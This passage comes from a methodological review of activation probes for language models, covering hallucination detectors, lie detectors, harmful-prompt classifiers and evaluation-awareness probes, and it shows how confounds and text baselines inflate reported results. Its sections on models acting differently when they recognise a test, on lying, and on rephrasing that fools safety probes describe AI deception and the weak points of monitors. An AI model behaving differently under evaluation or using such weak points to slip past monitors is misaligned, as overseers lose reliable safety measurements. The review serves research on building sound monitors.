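Choosing the best of many layers on the test data also favours the probe, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Kazei measured this effect by shuffling the labels. The best layer still beat a TF-IDF baseline by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one case in twenty. Margins of about a point therefore mean little in that experiment. Researchers should use validation data to choose both the layer and the baseline.

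### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features respond to something people can name, such as mentions of living rooms. Researchers hoped that a probe built on these features would need fewer examples and generalise better than one built on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B.

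The comparison used five baseline methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, with ten settings each. For each dataset, the selection procedure picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, first with only the baselines and then with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, the second round picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training data was scarce or classes were very unequal. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

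Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than probes on raw activations. Their SAE probe took the highest value of each feature across the prompt, and their baseline did the same with each entry of the raw activations. Taking the highest value makes sense for a feature that stands for a concept, but it works poorly for raw activations because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own.

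Kantamneni and colleagues tried this kind of pooling on 60 datasets. When the SAE probes and the baseline both used only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used the whole prompt and the baseline still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used the whole prompt, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so more than half of the SAE probes' apparent gain had come from using more tokens.

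One remaining argument for SAE probes is that people can see what the probes rely on. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 and responded mostly to full stops. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This is useful to know about the dataset, but the ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over millions of tokens of other text. They recommend putting as much effort into optimising the baselines as into the new method.

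### PARALLAX and its text score

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) asked how much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) comes from how the datasets are built. They ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B across six datasets, and four of the detectors on eleven more models. In four datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the model reads prewritten answers, and they say the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. They say the answers in the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, were freely generated and labelled afterwards.

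| AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (text similarity) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT-logp (token probabilities) | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among ten samples) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| P(True) (stated confidence) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SAPLMA (probe on one layer) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
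| DRIFT (probe on changes between layers) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The headline comparison is in the HaluEval column, where a text score without any access to the model beats every probe in the table. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that high scores on this dataset reflect wording. They define the text score as

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer)),

the similarity between the two answers to a question, which is 1 for identical word counts and 0 for no shared words.

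This formula can't work as a detector because it gives one number per pair of answers, and a detector has to score each answer separately. The cosine between a correct answer and a hallucinated one is the same in either order, so both answers get the same score. If a test set contains both answers of every pair, the positives and negatives have identical lists of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

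The 0.98 must therefore come from some other calculation. Perhaps the program compared each answer with the reference. The reference would then score 1 against itself and nearly every hallucinated answer would score less, so the AUROC would be close to 1 on any such dataset, whatever the wording. But a real detector has no reference answer to compare with, and this calculation would not explain the much lower 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A fair baseline would train a TF-IDF classifier on the labelled training answers and use it to score each test answer separately, without access to the answer it is paired with.

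Other results in *PARALLAX* still make the suspicion about HaluEval reasonable. When Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, though this also changed the task from recognising answers that ChatGPT had falsified to catching the model's own mistakes. DRIFT-logp is a fair baseline because it is a trained classifier that scores one answer at a time from its token probabilities. It reached 0.87 on HaluEval and also on MedHallu, a medical dataset with prewritten answers, where DRIFT reached only 0.55.

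HaluBench gives the best evidence in favour of probes. Both supervised probes scored 0.91, about 0.15 above the classifier on token probabilities, and they averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. The text score isn't a reliable comparison, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu give it as 0.77 in their results and as about 0.50 in a diagram. They also report that the HaluBench labels come from an automated language-model judge. If so, a language model reading the text can recover those labels and would be a natural baseline for the probes, but *PARALLAX* doesn't include one.

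DRIFT, the paper's new method, and SAPLMA, a 2023 method that uses logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer, perform equally well on HaluBench. A version of DRIFT that concatenates the activations of several layers instead of subtracting them also performs equally well, so the subtraction adds no measurable benefit on that benchmark.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents. The probes did score in that range, but the paper's full results also list 0.78 for a classifier on the variance of activations across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another method. Unless the 0.78 is a misprint, they are wrong to treat RAGTruth as unsolved.

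### ConfabQA: what the question already reveals

Kazei's dataset, ConfabQA, has 784 questions and separates whether the model answers correctly from whether the question is about a recent event, which earlier tests confounded. If a dataset contains only easy questions about the past and questions about events after the model's training, a probe for correct answers can succeed by recognising recent dates. ConfabQA adds obscure questions about the past, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

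Kazei compared them with four baselines on the same splits. The first uses TF-IDF on the question. The second uses eight simple features, such as the question's length and whether it names a year. The third adds the subject area to those features, and the fourth also adds the category (well-known, obscure or recent). The figures are percentage accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B.

| What the probe predicts | Most common class | Best of the four baselines | Probe at its best layer | Difference |
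|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, older questions only | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

Someone who compared the first probe only with the most common class would report a gain of 12.4 points, and about 10 of those are available from the question. The last row concerns questions that the model didn't get right, and asks whether it refused or confabulated, meaning that it confidently gave a wrong answer. Here the probe is well ahead. (Each difference compares two standalone performances, so it isn't a conditional gain.)

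The contrast between correctness and refusal is less certain than it appears in the table. The strongest baseline for correctness over all questions uses the category, which is a human judgement of difficulty that a program cannot extract from the question. Against TF-IDF alone, the gain for correctness is 5.7 points. The contrast also depends on the labels, which came from Qwen3-1.7B grading its own answers. When Kazei repeated the comparison with labels from a stricter grader that could search the web, the margin over TF-IDF rose to 9.8 points for correctness and fell to 3.9 for refusal, which reverses their order.

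The first word of Qwen's response is also a much simpler baseline for the refusal probe. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 confabulations, all of the refusals and only three of the confabulations began with one of a few such words. Reading the first word would therefore have classified 57 of the 60 correctly, or 95%. The probe's accuracy on the full set of refusals and confabulations was 89.4%, or 87.4% if both classes count equally. The probe's prediction isn't available any earlier than the first word, because the same forward pass produces both the activation and the word. The probe adds information beyond the question text, as Kazei claims, but probably not beyond the output.

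Llama 3.2 3B gave different results. Its refusal probe was only 2.2 points ahead on ConfabQA, where the model refused nearly everything it couldn't answer. To test correctness probes, Kazei drew 30 random samples from each of two larger trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each sample. Llama's probe beat the best baseline by an average of 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, while Qwen3-1.7B's probe gained 4.4 and 9.6. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama and its probe gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's frequent refusals, which counted as wrong answers, don't explain it either, since its probe still gained 20.8 and 17.7 points without them.

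Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions on which it had been confidently wrong. This is plausible, but the model families also differ in many other ways. The baselines are also weakest on this kind of data, because many trivia questions follow the same few templates with different names, and a word count trained on a few hundred of them can't identify which names are famous. A language model can, so using one as a baseline would show how much of the 20-odd points comes from Llama's internal information about its own knowledge.

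### When the wording misleads

Outperforming text baselines on examples designed to fool them can also show that a probe is useful. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict what a user's request requires of an AI agent. The probes predicted three yes/no labels: whether the agent has to look something up, whether it has to calculate or compare, and whether it has to change something in the world, such as by booking a flight. They were trained on 1,600 requests, using activations at the last prompt token in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The layers were chosen on separate validation data.

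On 920 test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The text baselines were less accurate: TF-IDF scored 83.3%, a classifier that also counted character sequences 86.0%, and one on sentence embeddings 84.1%. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong label. In one, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests checking live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On this set, accuracy fell to 58% to 62% for the probes and 36% to 39% for the text baselines.

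The probes' lead grew from about 8 points to more than 20, so they rely on more than typical vocabulary. But they also lost over 30 points, which suggests that they rely partly on vocabulary.

Choo and colleagues also asked the four models to classify the same 920 requests in words, after showing them four examples. The models got all three labels right in only 54% to 69% of cases, and the paper describes the information in their activations as "structured but silent". But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, and some of the labelling rules are hard to guess. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user plainly means to book one. Fine-tuning the models on the same 1,600 requests would be a fairer comparison.

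The labels depend only on the text of the request. To build the misleading set, Choo and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, label each request without seeing the intended answer, and they kept only the requests where the two matched. A strong language model can therefore recover these labels from the text alone, while the probes get them right about 60% of the time.

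## Separating the label from what goes along with it

The misleading requests that Choo and colleagues wrote are difficult because they break the usual link between a request's vocabulary and its label. Most test sets leave such links in place. For example, wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and test questions are more likely than ordinary requests to come with four options. A property that goes along with the label is a confound, and a probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting the confound instead of the property the label describes.

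### Why held-out data can't expose a confound

Suppose a layer stores both the label y and a confound c, each coded as +1 or −1, along two directions u and v:

h = y·u + c·v + noise.

Apart from the noise, a linear probe with weights w gives the score y(w·u) + c(w·v). If the label and the confound always agree in the training data, this becomes y(w·u + w·v). The fit then depends only on the sum w·u + w·v, so a probe that ignores the label (w·u = 0) can fit the data as well as one that ignores the confound. Logistic regression will rely mostly on whichever property separates the classes more cleanly. That is often the confound, since a layout or a stock phrase is easier to recognise than an intention.

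A probe that detects the label and a probe that detects only a confound both score well on held-out data from the same source, because the label and the confound still agree there. Collecting more data from that source doesn't distinguish the probes either. Even if the confound matches the label in only 95% of the positives and 95% of the negatives, a probe that detects only the confound has an AUROC of 0.95.

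A probe that reads the label and a probe that reads only a confound give different results only on examples where the confound and the label disagree. If the confound is equally common in both classes, the second probe's AUROC falls to 0.5, and if the link between the confound and the label is reversed, it falls to 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 on new data therefore usually means that the probe relies on a confound.

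Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-token activations of seven open models to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out data from the same sources. But the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions (malicious) and Alpaca (harmless) correctly classified only 0% to 7.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench. A likely reason is that HarmBench mostly phrases its prompts as instructions, as Alpaca does, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify them as harmless. Part of the drop could also come from using a fixed threshold that no longer fits the new data. However, one probe flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in another dataset and none of the malicious ones in HarmBench, so it also ranked those harmless prompts above all the malicious ones.

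Testing on another source shows that a probe depends on something specific to its training data, but not what that is. To identify it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts so that only the harmful content changed. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites but kept their content, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. Single words mattered too, as the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

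Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes learn superficial patterns. This is right for the probes they trained, but the training data included hardly any harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones, so nothing in training penalized relying on the phrasing. The activations may still separate harmful from harmless content. Training a probe on the malicious prompts together with their harmless rewrites would test this.

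A probe can rely on subject matter instead of the label, just as it can rely on phrasing. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) examines probes that predict how well language learners write. It attributes their poor results on other collections to links between proficiency and the topics and languages in the training texts.

### Reversing the link on purpose

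Lie detectors often have a confound in the system prompt, the instruction that sets up a conversation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In this dataset, the system prompt is enough to predict the label, because all the true answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt. They therefore built a second version that puts both answers after the same character prompt.

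They also wrote three test sets that each reverse one link:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples answered wrongly under a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
- Persona belief: the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer comes in round ones. For 7 + 6, the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

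The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for three earlier probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
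| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus cases where the instruction demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With separate prompts, the three earlier probes look equally good. With a shared prompt, the two probes whose training prompts revealed the label drop below chance, while the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changes. But that probe has the lowest AUROC in the table on the compliance test, where it ranks nearly every obedient wrong answer above the correct ones. Eight of the nine earlier probes in the full comparison score below 0.5 on this test.

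The new probe's training data included cases in which obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer, so its perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Its 0.976 with the shared character prompt is better evidence, although the false answer is also the obedient and more probable one there. Other confounds could still distort its scores. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three reversed tests but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt, so something that none of the three tests covers was distorting its scores.

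A probe can also pass this kind of test without special training. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether 25 models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences or only probable from improbable ones. Their probe is the mean difference between the two classes. In one condition, they built it from grammatical sentences in the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical sentences in the most probable fifth. If the probe tracked probability, it would then score improbable sentences as more grammatical. But on sentences from other datasets, average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose.

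Li and Kim also tested probes at the word just before a grammatical error, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump", and found no signal in any model. Their direction is still not entirely specific to grammar. Probes built on one grammatical contrast succeeded on another in 56% of combinations, but they also succeeded in 11% of combinations with datasets about other properties, such as plausibility or truth.

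### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety evaluations would be misleading. Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is, so researchers use probes instead.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a direction for Llama-3.3-70B from questions such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation. They subtracted the average activation for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers. They then scored the direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some from testing and others from deployment. The AUROC was 0.816 at the best layer, which they chose on these same prompts. For comparison, the AUROC was 0.584 for prompt length,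 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the direction does not simply exploit spurious correlations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) later applied probes to 35 models on the same part of the dataset and reported AUROCs of up to 0.86.

Length and special characters were too weak to support that conclusion. The testing prompts in this dataset are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on the prompts' word counts and got an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier was trained on labelled prompts from this dataset and the direction was not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the classifier's score shows that a direction related to the format or source of a prompt would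 do well here, whether or not it has anything to do with evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it also classified real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with a crossed design, which includes every combination of the label (evaluation or ordinary use) and the confound (benchmark or conversational format). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of exam and maths questions. The ordinary requests in conversational format came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. To get ordinary requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT requests as test questions.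 The evaluation prompts in conversational format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

The standard probe is a logistic regression on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests. The decorrelated probe was trained on all four cells. The last two columns show the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

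| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Decorrelated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation | Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment | Benchmark | Rewritten ShareGPT requests | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Deployment | Free-form | ShareGPT requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The standard probe's classifications follow the format in every row. Devbunova also ruled out length and tone as explanations. Benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for ShareGPT requests, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number of requests from each bin. When DeepSeek-V3 made the requests formal and academic but left them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none as evaluations.

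Rewriting can itself introduce a confound. DeepSeek-V3 included answers in some of the new test questions, but real benchmark questions don't contain answers. The standard probe initially classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, this rose to 94% to 95%, so the answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

The decorrelated probe, which could not use format as a shortcut, labelled all four groups almost perfectly at every layer tested. Devbunova takes this to mean that the activations do contain information about context and that a probe can learn it if the training data don't offer an easier cue.

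That conclusion is much weaker than the one about the standard probe, because the decorrelated probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise opening lines from MuTual and questions written by DeepSeek-V3 without detecting evaluation in general. The MuTual lines, which Devbunova describes as an approximation, are also shorter than the other prompts, and a single line of conversation contains little to suggest a test.

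Another of Devbunova's results is evidence against the probes tracking a general notion of evaluation. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests written for testing models, so they belong to the evaluation class by the definitions in the table. Both probes classified all 920 of these prompts as deployment. The decorrelated probe had recognised every MuTual line, but it failed completely on these new sources of free-form evaluation prompts.

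The meaning of the labels is also open to dispute. A user's question rewritten with four answer options is labelled deployment because of its source, but the model has no access to that source, and a person who saw only the rewritten question would probably also take it for a test question. If a model behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark, its evaluations are unreliable even if it responds only to format. A probe that detects format could help to find this problem, but it could not show whether the model would distinguish a test that looks like ordinary use from real use, which designers of realistic evaluations need to know.

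### Matched pairs still have a wording

Some researchers avoid the difference between benchmarks and chats by building the direction from matched pairs of prompts, which differ only in the property of interest. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations and then tested the direction on real user prompts from WildChat and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

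The pairs contain no benchmark questions, so they can't have tied the direction to benchmark format. But WildChat and MASK differ in format and subject as well as in context, and the direction may happen to be related to one of those differences. The AUROC was also below 0.5 at several layers. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's scores with how much awareness of being tested the models' responses showed. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no such awareness, which leaves little variation for any probe to predict.

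*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used directions built from contrasting prompts to predict whether a model would produce a certain marker in its output. Each direction's median AUROC across four benchmarks was between 0.45 and 0.56. One direction reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but was below chance on WildChat, so testing it only on the reasoning problems would have made it look like a very good probe.

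A matched pair also needs a particular sentence to frame the prompt as an evaluation, and Noël's main experiment tested how much the result depends on that sentence. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, and used the same task text in all 36 pairs. Noël then computed a mean difference for each pair and scored it on the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

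In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the wording determined whether larger models appeared more aware of evaluations. Noël kept the evaluation sentence fixed and varied the deployment sentence. Three deployment sentences gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign of this relationship, and both of their results lie within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording gave a similar slope on separate halves of the test prompts, and two other model families also produced both signs.

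The directions also varied with the wording. Two directions built with the same wording but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37. That is still far higher than for two random directions in thousands of dimensions, so the wordings may have some notion of evaluation in common. A single mean difference mixes any shared part with whatever is specific to its two sentences.

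Noël then took the prompt pairs released with one of the earlier studies and reversed the sign of randomly chosen pairs before averaging. This keeps the prompts and the method but removes the label's meaning. The resulting directions should carry no information about evaluation, but their distance from an AUROC of 0.5 was 70% to 116% of the published value. Their scores are high because the study uses the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, in either direction, and because the test prompts are easy to separate. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the published result corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the prompts were formatted.

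These results show that a score from one pair of sentences is a poor basis for comparing models. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine wordings, even if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Adding more test prompts hardly helps, because different wordings rank the models differently. The results don't show that models can't recognise evaluations, and Noël doesn't claim that they do.

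### Predicting correct answers in a looped model

Kirin's study of logic puzzles applies several controls in turn to a probe that predicts, early in the reasoning, whether the final answer will be correct. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token.

Kirin first had to deal with answer leakage, where the text that a probe reads already states the answer. This often happened in the earlier test, which cut the text just before the final-answer line. On GSM8K, the test cut the text sooner if the correct number appeared before that line, so the cutting point itself depended on the label. The GSM8K labels were also flawed, because many answers counted as wrong were only unfinished. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, but when Kirin raised the limit to 448, the model got 94.2% of its readable answers right.

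For the new test, Kirin chose the cut without looking at whether answers were correct. Kirin used the longest opening that contained no stated answer in at least 75% of the training responses, which was 48 tokens. A program then excluded the responses that stated an answer within those 48 tokens. The AUROCs given earlier, 0.758 for the probe and 0.515 for token confidence, come from the remaining 412 held-out responses, 45 of them wrong. The fixed cut also rules out length as an explanation, since every response contributes the same number of tokens. The program missed one way of stating an answer, but the probe kept its lead after the 15 affected responses were excluded.

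Difficulty was still a possible explanation, because token confidence is a weak indicator of how hard a puzzle is. Prompt length and the number of reasoning steps needed for the proof alone reached an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore drew the second set of 1,164 puzzles from the two hardest levels and fixed the analysis in advance. Token confidence combined with six facts about the question reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683. (One of the six facts was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.) The probe's large lead over token confidence is therefore no evidence that it reads anything beyond difficulty. The nearly equal scores don't show that it reads only difficulty, however, since two predictors can be right about different answers.

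Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Kirin sampled four answers per puzzle and paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same puzzle. Difficulty, topic and prompt length are the same for both answers in a pair, so a probe that used only the question would be right half the time. On 73 held-out pairs, the probe was right 74% of the time (95% interval: 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for a baseline that used token confidence and question features.

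However, two answers to one question can still differ in ways other than correctness. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong answer appeared earlier in the response than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. It may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer quickly, which often goes along with a mistake on these puzzles. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, and the group of 52 pairs is small enough that the probe could still have a modest signal there.

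The information is also available in the text. DeBERTa, the language model that Kirin fine-tuned as a text baseline, ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a simple classifier on word and character counts ranked 75% correctly. On the first set of puzzles, the comparison with DeBERTa depends on which final answer is graded, because the model solving the puzzles sometimes gives several. Kirin originally graded the last one, and with those labels DeBERTa's AUROC across questions was 0.770, about the same as the probe's. When Kirin graded the first answer instead, which changed fewer than 5% of the labels, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. That test had only 29 wrong answers left, so it is hard to say which comparison is more representative.

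It is also unclear whether the within-question signal exists outside these puzzles or in a closely related version of the model. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on 2,000 GSM8K problems, and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on the same puzzles with the related model. Both intervals include 50%, but they extend to 61% and 67%, so a weaker signal is possible in both cases.

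## Measuring what a probe adds to a baseline

On Kirin's second set of logic puzzles, the probe's AUROC of 0.683 was only 0.002 above that of the baseline with question features. But a single predictor that used both reached 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline. These are two different quantities:

standalone difference = AUROC(probe) − AUROC(baseline)

conditional gain = AUROC(baseline + probe) − AUROC(baseline)

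The standalone difference helps someone choose between the probe and the baseline when they can use only one, while the conditional gain helps someone who already has the baseline decide whether to add the probe. The second decision is more common, because people with access to a model's activations usually have its text and token probabilities too.

The conditional gain exceeds the standalone difference by AUROC(baseline + probe) − AUROC(probe), which is what the baseline adds to the probe. In this case that is 0.051. A probe can therefore be worth adding even if it does worse than the baseline by itself. (The 95% interval for Kirin's gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could still be zero.)

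### Conditional probing

Researchers who compared probes with a baseline used to report the difference between their standalone performances. That difference can be negative even when the activations add information to the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues gave the example of activations that store a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it, as with "watch", which can be a noun or a verb. These activations contain exactly what plain word vectors lack, but most words are unambiguous, so a probe on the activations would do worse than a probe on the word vectors.

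Their method, conditional probing, trains two probes. Let B be the baseline's features, H the activations and 0 a list of zeros as long as H. The result is

Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where the brackets mean that one list of numbers follows the other, and Perf is any measure of performance on held-out data. The zeros stand in for the missing activations. If Perf is the negative of the average log loss, the result estimates a conditional form of V-information, the information that a chosen family V of predictors can use:

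I_V(H → Y | B) = (lowest average loss in V with B alone) − (lowest average loss in V with B and H).

By the data processing inequality, the added information would be zero for every label if B were the complete text and V contained every possible function. So when B is the complete text, a positive result is possible only because V excludes some functions.

Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first layer did slightly better than its second on parts of speech only because words are easier to recognise there. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes, using ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. Probes on each layer alone beat the baseline by 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Probes given both the layer and the baseline beat it by 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity explained about half of it.

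In the twelve-layer network RoBERTa, the standalone difference for part of speech shrinks in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that this decline comes from information the word vectors already contain, and that the remaining part-of-speech information stays available much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors did not change the pattern across layers.

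### An example with two scores

Suppose the baseline and the probe each give one score, and within each class both scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Let a be the distance between the two classes' average baseline scores, b the same distance for the probe, and ρ the correlation between the two scores within a class.

The difference between a random positive's baseline score and a random negative's is then normal with mean a and variance 2. The baseline's AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For several scores, the best weighted sum has a separation d given by

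d² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, and AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

Here μ lists the separations of the individual scores and Σ is their covariance matrix within a class. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, use this formula for combinations of medical markers. With two scores it becomes

d² = a² + (b − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²).

The table applies it to a baseline with a separation of 1.8 and an AUROC of 0.898.

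| Probe's separation | Probe's AUROC alone | Correlation with baseline | AUROC of both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.898 | 0.9 | 0.904 | 0.006 |
| 1.8 | 0.898 | 0 | 0.964 | 0.066 |
| 1.62 | 0.874 | 0.9 | 0.898 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.944 | 0.046 |

The first two probes perform equally well alone, but the second adds eleven times as much because its errors are independent of the baseline's. The third probe adds nothing despite an AUROC of 0.874. Its separation of 1.62 is the same as that of a noisy copy of the baseline with a correlation of 0.9 (0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62).

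The fourth probe can't predict the label alone, but it adds 0.046 to the baseline's AUROC. Suppose the baseline counts alarming words, so that long texts score high whether or not they are harmful, and the probe detects only length, which is unrelated to the label. The best combination is the baseline score minus 0.6 times the probe score. This removes 36% of the baseline's variance within each class, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.8. The separation between the classes rises from 1.8 to 1.8/0.8 = 2.25 standard deviations. Statisticians call a variable like this probe a suppressor. A conditional gain can therefore come from something as simple as length if the baseline doesn't already account for it.

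A low correlation between a probe and a baseline is often a sign that the probe adds information. In simulations mentioned in *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, the benefit of combining markers shrank as their correlation rose toward 0.7 and above. But a high correlation is a bad sign only when the two scores separate the classes about equally well, as in the first row. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe for grammatical sentences beat the model's own sentence probabilities and correlated only weakly with them. The two scores may well complement each other, and testing a predictor that uses both would measure how much.

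### Fitting the combined predictor

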